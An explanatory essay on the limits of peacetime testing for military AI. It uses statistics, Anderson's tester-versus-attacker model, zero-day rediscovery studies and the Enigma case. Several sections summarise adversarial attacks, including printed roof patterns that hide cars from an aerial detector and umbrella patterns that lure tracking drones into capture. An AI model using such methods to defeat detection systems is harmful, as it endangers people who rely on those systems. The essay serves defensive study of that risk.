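# What peacetime testing can and cannot say about an adversary's undisclosed exploits against military AI

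## What a weapons test measures and what it would mean to bound a risk

Armed forces test a weapon before they issue it and use the results to estimate how often it will fail in service. That estimate is harder to trust when the weapon uses machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An enemy who studies such software may find an input that makes it fail on demand. An *exploit* is a worked-out way to make a system fail as the attacker chooses. An *undisclosed exploit* is one that its holder keeps secret, so that the defender does not know it exists. A state that has one may well save it for a war. Whether peacetime testing can put an upper limit on that danger is both a statistical question and a security question.

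Suppose an army wants a surveillance drone that flies over a road and marks every vehicle in its video, so that an operator can act on the marks. The army flies 300 trials over ordinary country with ordinary crews, and the software finds the vehicle every time. A trial in realistic conditions with the system's ordinary users is called an *operational test*, unlike the tests engineers run during development. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires the department's director of operational testing to judge whether such weapons have met standards for testing "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". The quoted words appear in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from the American scientific advisory body's study of how the Air Force should test AI.

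### How clean trials limit random failure

Let p be the unknown probability that the drone misses a vehicle on a randomly chosen trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so it is evidence against a large p. Statisticians usually find the value of p at which the run would have had a 5% chance of happening, and rule out every higher value "at 95% confidence".

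That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, as *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) explains. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the limit is 1% (the exact solution is 0.99%). A single miss would raise it to about 1.6%.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon with no complications in 30 operations can exclude a complication rate above 10%, but cannot exclude a lower one.

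The 1% for the drone is a *bound*, an upper limit on the probability of failure, stated with a level of confidence and the conditions under which it holds. The true rate may be far lower, so the bound is not an estimate of how often the drone fails. Tighter bounds quickly require many more trials. To show a miss rate below one in a million, the army would need three million trials without a miss. Researchers who study self-driving cars have met the same problem, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeats an earlier conclusion that some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could demonstrate that reliability on its own.

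The conditions matter more here than the cost. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, set them out for self-driving cars. They start from the operational profile, a probability distribution that gives each possible scene a weight according to how often it will occur in actual use. The probability of failure is then the total weight of all the scenes in which the system fails:

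P(failure) = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a scene, Op(x) is its weight in the operational profile, and I(x) is 1 if the system fails in that scene and 0 otherwise. Trials bound this quantity only if the testers draw scenes with the same weights the scenes will have in use.

The trials must also be independent, but in practice they seldom fully are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call this assumption "only approximate, at best", because one decision by the software can be linked to the next. For example, 300 consecutive frames of the same lorry are much closer to one trial than to 300.

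Ordinary mismatches between trials and use are a familiar problem. If the army flew all its trials in summer, the 1% does not carry over to snow. But the testers can foresee snow and fly more trials in it, and nobody chooses the weather to exploit the drone's weaknesses.

### When the enemy picks the scene

Suppose the software misses a vehicle every time a certain pattern is on its roof, and that pattern appears by accident in one ordinary scene in a billion. The chance that it appears in any of 300 trials is about 300 in a billion, or 3 in 10 million. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the army would have to sample about three billion scenes, which would take 95 years at one scene a second.

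The army's bound would still be correct. In ordinary use the blind spot adds one billionth to the probability of failure, far below 1%.

An enemy who knows the pattern paints it on every lorry. The scene whose weight was one in a billion now has a weight close to one, and the drone misses nearly every lorry. The software and the set of scenes in which it fails, I(x), are the same as before, but the enemy has changed the operational profile. If the enemy can mark only a share q of its vehicles, the miss rate is q + (1 − q)p. With a fifth of them marked, it is at least 20%, however many trials the drone passed beforehand.

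Engineers who care about everyday reliability have good reason to leave such faults alone, because repairing them hardly changes how often the system fails. Zhao and colleagues mention a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. But someone who knows how to trigger one of these faults doesn't have to wait for it to cause a failure by chance.

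A chosen failure also defeats the usual remedy of sending more drones. Glare or dust that hides a lorry from one drone may not hide it from another at a different angle. But every drone that runs the same model has the same blind spot, so a second and third are likely to miss the painted lorry too.

The army can also search for failures deliberately instead of sampling ordinary scenes. A *red team* is a group with authority to attack its own side's system in order to find weaknesses, which engineers can then work on. A red team's failure to find any is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues distinguish tests designed to find defects from tests that draw on the operational profile. Looking for defects does not by itself yield a probability of failure, because the testers did not choose scenes in proportion to how often they occur in real use. So 300 failed attacks by a red team do not put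 a 1% limit on the enemy's chance of success, since the enemy will not draw its attack at random from the red team's list.

### Why learned models have such inputs

The painted roof is made up, but researchers have known for over a decade that such inputs exist for image-recognition models. They call them *adversarial examples*, meaning inputs crafted to make a model give a wrong answer. Some are images altered too slightly for a person to see the change.

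A model receives a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels as a list of 196,608 numbers. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its answers are correct on the training images, which are a tiny fraction of all possible lists. Training does little to determine the model's answers away from those images. An attacker can work out how to adjust the pixels using the same calculation that engineers use to adjust the weights.

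A simplified case shows how much more a chosen change to an image can do than a random one. In it, the model's score is the sum of the n numbers in the image, each multiplied by a weight of size w. If every number moves up or down at random by a tiny amount ε, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about εw√n. If each direction is chosen to lower the score, the effects add up to εwn. With n = 196,608, the chosen change shifts the score about 443 times as much as the random one, although each number changes by the same amount. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but the arithmetic helps explain why a model can withstand random noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern that someone has calculated.

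In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of attack physically, in a car park, against a system much like the drone above. They retrained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to find cars from overhead. Then they pasted a pattern of random colours onto the cars in several hundred photographs, ran the detector, and altered the colours step by step to lower its highest "objectness score", which is its confidence that a spot holds an object. They penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce, and varied the pattern's angle, size and brightness so that it would still work outdoors. They then printed it as either a sheet of about 119 by 84 centimetres for the roof or three strips, each 3.2 metres long, to lay around the car.

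The team filmed three cars from a drone at 60 metres and from a building at 40 metres. Average scores fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the placement. One car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288. In digital tests on the street scene, the optimised patterns cut scores by 71% to 81%, compared with 22% to 29% for random patterns of the same size.

The field result is weaker than it may look. The team tested only three cars and one detector of middling accuracy, and did not print any random patterns for comparison, so some of the drop outdoors may have come from covering the roof. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports digital tests in which a standard accuracy measure fell from 56% to 20% with a random pattern on the roof and to 6% with an optimised one. Covering the roof accounted for most of the drop,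 and optimisation removed most of the remaining accuracy. Digital tests were also an unreliable guide to placement. In Du and colleagues' digital tests on the street scene, the strips around the car beat the roof sheet, but outdoors they did worse than it, so an attacker who wants a dependable exploit needs field trials too.

How any of this carries over to combat is an open question. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is building a red team for battlefield AI through a programme called *SABER*. According to the programme, nobody has yet practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of such systems "remain largely unknown". This gives little support to either side of the argument.

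### What the attacker knows

How bad the blind spot is depends on who might find it. A *threat model* is a stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can do. Du and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to hide the cars in one locality, can print patterns and put them in place, and knows everything about the detector. Security researchers call that last assumption *white-box access*, meaning the attacker can see the model's internals. With *black-box access*, the attacker can only feed the model inputs and watch the outputs.

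Du and colleagues chose white-box access because it is the worst case for the defender. The National Academies committee thought it a poor guide to practice and judged that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to work against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But the committee conceded that an attack developed on a more accessible model may work on the protected one.

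Consumer drones that follow a person provide evidence for that concession. Such a drone maintains its distance by keeping the box around the person at a constant size in the picture. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the box shrink, so that the drone flies closer to compensate. On a drone the researchers had built themselves, with white-box access to the tracking model, the umbrella drew the drone close enough every time to capture it, crash it or attack its sensors. They then tried umbrellas on three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect, and captured or crashed those as well. Following a person is a different task from finding vehicles, and a consumer drone is easier to attack than a military one, but the result makes it hard to treat secrecy about the model as sufficient protection.

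### Three claims that a clean record can seem to support

The army needs different evidence to show that its drone works, that it resists known attacks, and that it resists attacks nobody on the army's side has seen. People can easily read its 300 clean trials as showing all three.

The trials directly support the claim that the drone works in ordinary use. If they were independent and resembled ordinary use, the miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence.

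To show that the drone resists a known attack, the army has to carry out that attack in tests. The 3/n rule applies again because the testers can now draw their scenes from the enemy's profile. If they put one roof pattern into 300 varied scenes and the drone finds the vehicle in all of them, they can set an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate for that pattern in those conditions. Armed forces test known attacks through methods such as threat-representative testing, which uses stand-ins that behave like the enemy systems and tactics described by intelligence, and adversary emulation, in which a team reproduces a particular adversary's recorded methods. The limit covers only the attacks tested, so setting the same limit for a slightly different pattern takes another 300 scenes.

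The claim that the drone resists attacks nobody on its side has seen covers every pattern the enemy could devise within its means. One working exploit would refute the claim, but failing to find one does not prove it. Success against known attacks is weak support, because the National Academies committee found that researchers design their defences against known attacks and that these defences "are not effective for novel attacks". The committee was judging the research of 2023, and its finding may not always hold. For some narrow, exactly defined sets of input changes, a mathematical proof can guarantee that a model's output will not change, which is known as certified robustness. Outside those sets, any limit on the danger depends on assumptions about the attacker, especially about how the enemy's search for flaws compares with the tester's.

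## Tester and attacker searching for the same flaws

An army testing its drone and an enemy hoping to defeat it are both looking for ways to make the same software fail. The army can repair whatever it finds first. How often it finds a flaw first depends on how many flaws there are, how hard each one is to find, and how many hours each side spends looking. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives a simple model of this contest. The model is about ordinary software, but it is a good place to start.

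### A million bugs

Suppose a large product such as Windows 2000 contains 1,000,000 bugs, and someone testing at random would need 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and copy its list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian works for the British Army and has to find the bugs before Paddy does. With the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from outside laboratories, he gets 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

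There are a million bugs, and each turns up about once in a billion hours of testing, so a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours. Paddy, the attacker, works about 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, has 10,000 times as many hours and finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. The chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is therefore about 1%.

For the same inputs, Anderson's paper has Brian finding 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. Both figures are ten times too high, and would be right only if Brian had 100,000,000 hours a year. Anderson's textbook retells the story in its chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*, with a follower of bin Laden attacking the American army, and gives the correct figures of 10,000 and 1% for the same inputs. The correction strengthens the argument, because a tester with 10,000 times the attacker's effort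 now misses the attacker's bug 99 times in 100.

The general formula is short. If a flaw takes M hours to find on average, each hour of random testing has a chance of 1/M of hitting it. The chance of missing it for T hours in a row is (1 − 1/M)^T, which is very close to exp(−T/M). So the chance that T hours of testing find one given flaw is

P(found) = 1 − exp(−T/M)

In Brian's first year, T/M is 0.01, so the chance is just under 1%. To reach 95%, he needs T to be about 3M, as in the rule of three, which is three billion hours and would take him 300 years.

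In Anderson's paper, Brian finds Paddy's bug after ten years, but the stated inputs give him only a 9.5% chance of finding it by then. In the textbook, the army also succeeds after ten years, but it first drafts 50,000 computer science graduates to raise its effort to 100,000,000 hours a year. Its chance of finding the bug is still only 63%. By then the attacker has found nine more bugs, and the chance that the army knows all ten is about 1%.

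A reserve of several exploits is much harder to eliminate than a single one. Suppose an enemy holds ten, and testing has a 90% chance of finding each. If the ten chances are independent, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) of finding them all and a 65% chance that at least one survives. To bring that down to 5%, the army would need a 99.5% chance of finding each exploit, which would take about 530 years at Brian's pace.

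### Getting there first

The old saying that attackers need one flaw while defenders need them all is only partly right. *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, by Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, begins with a model based on it. In a program with 20 errors, where each searcher has a 1% chance of finding any given error, seven attackers have a 75% chance of finding at least one. Finding all 20 with the same probability takes 424 defenders. The paper then points out that this overstates the defenders' task, because they only have to find each error before the attackers do.

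Anderson's example looks quite different when treated as a race to find each bug first. Brian, the tester, searches 10,000 times as fast as Paddy, the attacker, so he reaches any given bug first about 99.99% of the time. But in a program with a million bugs, Paddy would still find about 100 of them first in the long run. With 1,000 bugs, the expected number would be 0.1. A well-funded tester can therefore find every bug before an attacker does in a small program but still be beaten to some in a large one.

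### When harder search makes no difference

Real bugs vary in how hard they are to find, so testers find the easy ones first and then progress slows. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* uses a version of the model in which every bug has its own discovery time. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour exposes a failure is about K/t, where the constant K depends on the original quality of the code. Studies of IBM's mainframe software and many other systems found this slow improvement. Engineers of safety-critical systems have a rule that a system that should run a million hours between failures needs at least a million hours of testing.

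Anderson used this to ask whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders. Suppose secrecy makes every bug λ times harder to find, for everyone. In t hours, the tester now finds only as many bugs as they would have found in t/λ hours without secrecy. More bugs therefore remain, and a searcher unaffected by the secrecy would find them at a rate of λK/t. But secrecy also slows the attacker by a factor of λ, so the attacker still finds bugs at a rate of K/t, as before.

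The outcome therefore depends on factors that affect one side more than the other. If only the attacker lacks the source code, its rate falls to K/(λt), but an enemy who steals the design removes the tester's advantage. Speed of repair also matters, because a known bug remains usable until someone fixes it. According to a study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them.

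The cancellation depends on bugs ranging from very easy to very hard to find. In the story of Paddy and Brian, all the bugs are equally hard to find and Brian removes only 1% of them a year, so making search ten times harder for both would mean that Paddy waits ten years for his first bug. The K/t version also gives the tester much better odds. With K near 1, ten million hours of testing leave about ten million hours between failures, and an attacker with 1,000 hours has roughly one chance in 10,000 of finding anything. Paddy, facing a million equally rare bugs, has a 63% chance in his first year. Anderson calls the million-bug system "an extreme case", so the story shows how bad the tester's odds can get in unusual conditions.

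Testers and attackers often search differently, though both versions assume they search alike. Anderson notes that after one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second tester may quickly find several bugs. The textbook makthe stronger claim that a tester's results give almost no information about how the program will perform in another environment, such as one an enemy has arranged.

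### Three ways out

Anderson's 2001 paper considers three ways in which a defender might escape these odds.

If only 1% of the million bugs are critical to security, Paddy needs 100,000 hours to find one, so he will have to recruit 100 volunteers or trade with other groups. But Brian's chance of having found that particular bug is still 1%. The scarcity of critical bugs slows a man with a day job much more than a state, which can hire 50 full-time researchers and reach 100,000 hours in about a year.

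A single repair may remove many bugs at once. In Anderson's example, half of the critical bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for and overwrites neighbouring memory. A new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, might block them all, which would double the attacker's search time. If the share were 90%, the figure used in the textbook, the search would take ten times as long. According to the textbook, engineers spent many years on this class of bug without quite eliminating it, while new classes kept appearing.

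The third way is to keep the critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. This is the strongest of the three because it reduces the number of races. Anderson doubted that commercial vendors would do it, since tight security makes work harder for the developers they want to attract. The textbook's example is a mail guard, a simple program that controls which messages may leave a secret network. For the drone, the equivalent might be a short program that blocks any release of weapons outside an approved area. Testers could check such a program thoroughly, and it would limit the damage from a mistaken target, but it would not help the drone detect a lorry that its recognition software misses.

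### Can anyone count an AI model's failures?

Anderson's million has no clear equivalent for the recognition software, because its failures can't be divided into clear units. A bug in ordinary code usually has a location, and an engineer can fix it by rewriting a few lines. The painted roof from the previous section has no such location in the model. If the pattern still works with one square repainted, it is unclear whether the enemy has found a second flaw or the same one again. Counting every image that fools the drone will give an astronomical number, while counting underlying causes may give one.

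The discovery formula works better, because it only requires a flaw that the tester can define. The army can group the roof patterns that work into a family and ask how long a given search takes to find one. Random trials would almost never find a pattern like the ones that Du and colleagues calculated. M therefore depends on the search method as well as the flaw, and an M measured with random trials is a poor guide to an enemy who calculates patterns. The army can calculate them too, and it has full access to its own model, so this need not favour either side.

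Repair is a more serious difference. Engineers who retrain a model to resist one pattern change weights that the model also uses for everything else. Retraining may remove a whole family of failures, the machine-learning version of the new compiler, but it may also introduce new ones. In either case, the hours the army spent testing the old model no longer fully count towards the new one, so t in the K/t formula resets to a lower value.

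### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A *zero-day* is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The *rediscovery rate* is the share of one party's secret flaws that others find independently within a given period. Two studies measured this rate in 2017 and got rather different results.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used records that outsiders almost never see. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes them as 207 exploits that one private group, code-named BUSBY, developed between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. The median share that others had found and disclosed was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.76% over 365 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

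The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last, though the sample may have been too small to show one.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris collected 2,679 reports from public records, mostly of serious flaws, covering the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party reported it independently, and found that 340, or 12.7%, had been. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure rests on two duplicates among 57 records.

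These figures correct an earlier version from July 2017, which Naked Security reported as finding that 15% to 20% of more than 4,300 flaws were rediscovered within a year. Cybersecpolitics (2017), a security blog, objected that professional flaw-finders would believe 5% a year but would suspect an error in the data at 20%. Herr and colleagues then found that they had trusted Chrome's "duplicate" labels, some of which marked repeat reports from one person, while others came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated system for feeding junk input to a program until it crashes. They rechecked the records by hand, and the rates fell. The blog was right about the data, but professional instinct is weak evidence of how often flaws are rediscovered, since a researcher seldom learns that someone else has quietly found the same flaw.

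The two studies' estimates still differ by a factor of about two, mainly because they covered different groups of people. Ablon and Bogart compared BUSBY's secret collection with flaws that later became public. They suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from people who publish, and use different methods, with more analysis by hand. Herr and colleagues compared people who all report their finds, often using similar tools on the same popular products. Their figure is too low even for that population, because they could see a second report only if it came before the public repair, and people have little reason to report a flaw after that. An enemy's reserve is probably more like BUSBY's collection than like the flaws Herr and colleagues studied.

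The share of flaws found more than once also varies with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most serious flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next grade down. A leaked set of tools belonging to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, provides a little evidence about a state's own stock. Of five serious flaws in it, one had already come to light elsewhere. Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into that 20%, because nobody outside the agency knows how the five compare with the rest of its stock.

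The table shows the results of putting these rates into the formulas above, assuming that the yearly chance stays constant and that flaws are independent. The first assumption makes the defender's position look better than it is, since Herr and colleagues found that rediscovery levels off within a few months.

| Yearly chance that others find a given flaw | Where the rate comes from | Years until that chance reaches 95% | Chance that at least one of ten exploits survives ten years |
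|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Anderson's example, corrected | 300 | over 99.9% |
| 5.76% | Ablon and Bogart, secret exploits | 50 | over 99.9% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all products | 22 | 95% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android only | 12 | 59% |

Real searchers find the same flaws more often than Anderson assumed. Even at the highest rate, though, an adversary with ten exploits would more likely than not still have at least one that nobody else had found after a decade. These rates are for software that millions of people use and that outsiders earn money by breaking. A military drone has far fewer users and outside searchers, so the army would have to do nearly all the rediscovering itself.

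A defender can at least measure how much its own testers' findings overlap. If one red team finds 40 flaws, a second finds 50, and 10 are on both lists, the second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 200, including 120 that neither team has found. Anderson's textbook describes a related method in which engineers plant 100 errors in the code. If testers find 70 of them along with 70 real ones, about 30 real ones probably remain.

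Both estimates assume that the unknown flaws are as easy to find as the known ones, but according to the textbook, the reality is almost always worse. Two teams with the same training will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, and this large overlap will make the estimated total too low. The method therefore estimates how many flaws people like the testers would eventually find. Applying it to an AI model also requires an agreed way to decide when two teams have found the same flaw.

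### If machines do the searching

Automated flaw-finding software changes the number of hours available for searching, and AI systems that can read and attack code could change it enormously. If both sides had such systems, secrets would last for a different length of time, although Anderson's cancellation implies that the chance of finding something new in the next hour would stay the same.

Suppose AI multiplies both Paddy's and Brian's hours by 1,000. Brian still finds 99.99% of the bugs first, and Paddy still finds about 100 first. But the average time Brian takes to find a given bug falls from 100 years to about five weeks. Five weeks in, Paddy can expect to hold about 37 bugs that Brian hasn't found, and after a year, 0.05. At the old speed, his reserve would have kept growing for a century. Faster search on both sides therefore hurts whoever wants to save exploits for later, and most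 of the danger falls in the first weeks after a new version comes out.

This depends on Brian repairing a million bugs in a year without adding new ones. Anderson jokes that the maker would stop reading Brian's reports long before then, and repair may well be the bottleneck. It also depends on both sides getting the speed-up. If only Paddy had it, he would find 1,000 bugs in a year and Brian would know of about ten of them.

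If searchers who use similar AI models find the same flaws, the army's testing covers more of the enemy's reserve than the random model allows. Herr and colleagues count it as rediscovery when two parties find a flaw with the same tool, reasoning that attackers are likely to use any widely available tool. Ablon and Bogart report that automated testing with junk inputs often finds different flaws from manual analysis. Together these suggest that searchers are more likely to find the same flaws when they use similar tools and methods. The records in both studies end by 2017, so they cannot show how much either matters for AI models that search code.

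A careful enemy can also exploit the overlap. If it knows or can guess which tool the army uses, it can run the same tool and discard every flaw it finds. The flaws it keeps are then ones that the army's search is bad at finding, so the average rediscovery rate no longer applies to them. The army can make this harder by searching in several ways and keeping at least some of them secret.

### Why a holder stays silent

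Whoever finds an exploit must then decide whether to report it or keep it for attacks. Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have discovered a new way into Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency gets credit for its own successful operations, and its superiors will probably never hear about the foreign attacks that a report would have prevented. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* quotes another argument for silence, that an adversary who learns of a flaw through disclosure can protect itself and still keep its own secret flaws in reserve.

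That explains why the holder doesn't report the exploit. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev, in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), explain why it may not use it either. They describe a cyber weapon by two probabilities. Its *stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next time if its owner uses it now. Its *persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next time if its owner leaves it alone. Let V be the value of having a working exploit next year, and s the gain from using it today. Using it yields s + SV and waiting yields PV, if the owner does not discount the future. The owner should therefore attack only when

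s > (P − S)V

An attacker should save exploits that last a long time unused but are likely to be discovered once used. If the loss rate is constant, the average exploit life of 6.9 years reported by Ablon and Bogart implies a yearly persistence of about 0.87. A roof pattern probably has low stealth, because an army that keeps losing sight of lorries will eventually look at the roofs. If its stealth (S) is 0.2, the enemy should hold the pattern until the gain from using it that day exceeds about two-thirds of its whole future value. For most armies, that means waiting for a war, and probably for an important battle in it.

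Enemies are most careful not to use their most valuable exploits, so the army would see a peacetime decade without attacks on the drone whether or not the enemy had such an exploit. The absence of attacks would be reassuring if enemies used exploits as they found them.

### What the holder cannot know

An enemy who waits to use a secret exploit may lose it, because software changes. The Intercept (2017) reported that the short-lived quarter of BUSBY's exploits stopped working because of repairs or upgrades. Sometimes a programmer rewriting code accidentally removes a flaw that nobody on the defending side knew about. If exploits are lost at a constant rate, one with an average life of 6.9 years has a 48% chance of still working after five years. Ablon and Bogart therefore advise attack planners to rely on any particular exploit mainly for the short term.

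The army benefits from this only if it keeps changing the system. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" when it is in a product that its maker no longer updates. Retraining the drone's model every few months might defeat a pattern that an enemy had calculated for an older version, but it might not, because some patterns work on models the attacker has never seen. Frequent updates also create new flaws and give the testers less time with each version.

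The enemy can seldom rehearse, either. It can paint lorries and fly its own drone over them, but it will rarely have the army's current software, cameras and settings. Small differences matter, as Du and colleagues found when they tested their patterns outdoors. A trial against the real drone would show whether a pattern works, but it might also reveal the pattern to the army. With ten independent exploits, each with a 48% chance of still working, an enemy can be 99.9% sure that at least one works without knowing which. That is enough for an opponent who can try them one after another, but a surprise attack that depends on a particular exploit is risky.

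Defenders can worsen an attacker's gamble without finding any flaws. Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that a defence succeeds when finding a flaw and using it undetected costs an attacker more than it gains. Watching for signs of attack, limiting what one compromised part can reach and responding quickly all raise that cost. For the drone, this might mean adding a second kind of sensor, or having crews report when known traffic vanishes from the video. The argument is sound, but Gaynor made it about systems that protect assets with a price. An enemy in a war may be willing to spend almost anything to blind the other side for one morning. Gaynor concedes that the method depends on an accurate estimate of the attacker, and that a defender who underestimates the attacker can work carefully and still conclude that a vulnerable system is safe.

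## Stolen designs, from the Enigma cipher to AI models

Anderson found that keeping a design secret changes little if it slows the tester and the attacker equally, but that an enemy who steals the design gains an advantage over the tester. The Enigma cipher machine, which German forces used throughout the Second World War, shows how much such a theft can help an enemy. Records from both sides, now open, show that a German official sold documents about the machine to the French, that Polish mathematicians used them to break it, and that German reviewers kept judging it safe.

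### The machine and its keys

Enigma looked like a portable typewriter with 26 keys and 26 lamps, one for each letter. Pressing a key sent current through three wired drums to a fourth, which sent it back through them by another path to light a lamp. The clerk wrote down that lamp's letter. Each press also turned the right-hand drum one step, so pressing the same key again usually lit a different lamp. A recipient with the same settings typed in the cipher letters and read the message from the lamps.

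The military version also had a plugboard, on which cables swapped six pairs of letters. Clerks took each day's settings, the daily key, from a printed monthly table. According to *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, Rejewski's own account of the work, the three drums could stand in 105,456 combinations of order and position, and the plugboard multiplied that by about 100 billion. Trying them all at a million keys a second would take more than 300 years. The Germans concluded that an enemy with a captured machine still could not read their messages without the key.

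### What Hans-Thilo Schmidt sold

Schmidt worked in the German army's cipher office. French intelligence recruited him in 1931 and paid him well, according to Foucrier (2023). On 8 November that year, he handed over copies of the two main Enigma manuals, one on operating the machine and one on setting its keys, according to the historical site Crypto Cellar. The French army's archives still hold the papers that the French officer Gustave Bertrand collected from him, and *Interesting Enigma article* (2020) reproduces a summary of Jean-François Bouchaudy's study of them.

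None of this revealed the wiring inside the drums, the machine's main secret. But Bertrand passed his material, including the daily keys for September and October 1932, to the Polish Cipher Bureau. The bureau had been intercepting Enigma messages since 1928 and had already given up on them once. In September 1932 it hired three young mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, and that autumn it gave Rejewski the problem to work on alone.

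### How Rejewski recovered the wiring

For every message, the sender chose three letters as the drums' starting position. He enciphered them twice, in case of poor reception, and began the message with the six resulting letters. The first and fourth letters therefore stood for the same unknown letter, enciphered three steps apart.

If the first and fourth letters were d and v in one message, v and p in another, and p and f in a third, Rejewski wrote the chain d-v-p-f and continued it until it returned to d. On the day he uses as an example, the 26 letters formed chains of 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1 letters. About 60 messages were enough to complete a day's chains. He also guessed that clerks would often choose lazy settings such as aaa, which helped him work out how the machine had scrambled the whole alphabet at each of the six steps.

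He then wrote an equation for each step. For the first it was

A = S H P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ H⁻¹ S⁻¹

Each letter in the equation stands for a rearrangement of the alphabet, and ⁻¹ reverses it. A is the scrambling he had worked out, S is the plugboard, H is the wiring from the plugboard to the drums, N is the right-hand drum, and Q is everything beyond it. P moves each letter one place along the alphabet to account for the drum's turning. The other five equations have two to six such moves instead of one.

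That left six equations with four unknowns, S, H, N and Q, which he could not solve directly. The stolen keys supplied S. For H, he first assumed that the connections followed the order of the keyboard, as they did in a commercial Enigma the bureau had bought. This was wrong, and he lost so much time to it that the bureau nearly abandoned the work again. He then guessed, correctly, that the military machine's connections ran in alphabetical order. With S and H known, he could combine the equations to eliminate Q and find N.

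The Germans changed the order of the drums every quarter, and the stolen key settings covered two months in different quarters. A different drum was therefore on the right in each month, and Rejewski could use the same method to find the wiring of both. The remaining wiring was then fairly easy to find. One of the manuals helped him settle the details because it contained a real message and its real encipherment, which later editions replaced with an invented example.

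Rejewski called the stolen material "the decisive factor". He knew of a way to find the wiring without it, but that method was imperfect and laborious. He doubted that the bureau would have paid several people to work on it for long with no promise of success.

German attempts to break Typex, a British cipher machine that also used wired drums, suggest the same conclusion. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified National Security Agency study, reports that the Germans captured several Typex machines at Dunkirk, but without the drums. Weierud and Zabell's *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (2019) reports that a German army team made some theoretical progress on Typex but had effectively given up by the autumn of 1941 because it lacked the wiring. The comparison is rough, since the machines differed and the Germans may have tried less hard.

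### Why the number of keys misled

The plugboard accounted for nearly all of the enormous number of keys, but it gave very little protection against this attack. Swapping letters on the plugboard changes which letters appear in a chain but not the chain's length, so an attacker who looks only at the lengths can ignore the plugboard and consider 105,456 possibilities.

The Poles built a device called a cyclometer to measure the chain lengths for each of those combinations, and recorded the lengths on cards. The work took over a year, but afterwards they could find a day's key in 10 to 15 minutes. In November 1937, just as they finished, the Germans replaced the reflecting drum and the Poles had to start again. They still deciphered about 75% of the Enigma messages they intercepted during a two-week count in early 1938.

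The German figure correctly measured how long it would take to try every key in turn, but an attack that did not try every key could take less time. Miller, of the National Security Agency, writes that the huge number gave German forces undeserved confidence, and the title of a paper by Ratcliff (2003), *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, makes the same point. Waldemar Werther, a German air force officer who directed codebreaking on part of the Eastern Front, complained that trained mathematicians often just calculated how many possibilities a system allowed, "the system being generally broken by others".

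### What the German reviewers examined

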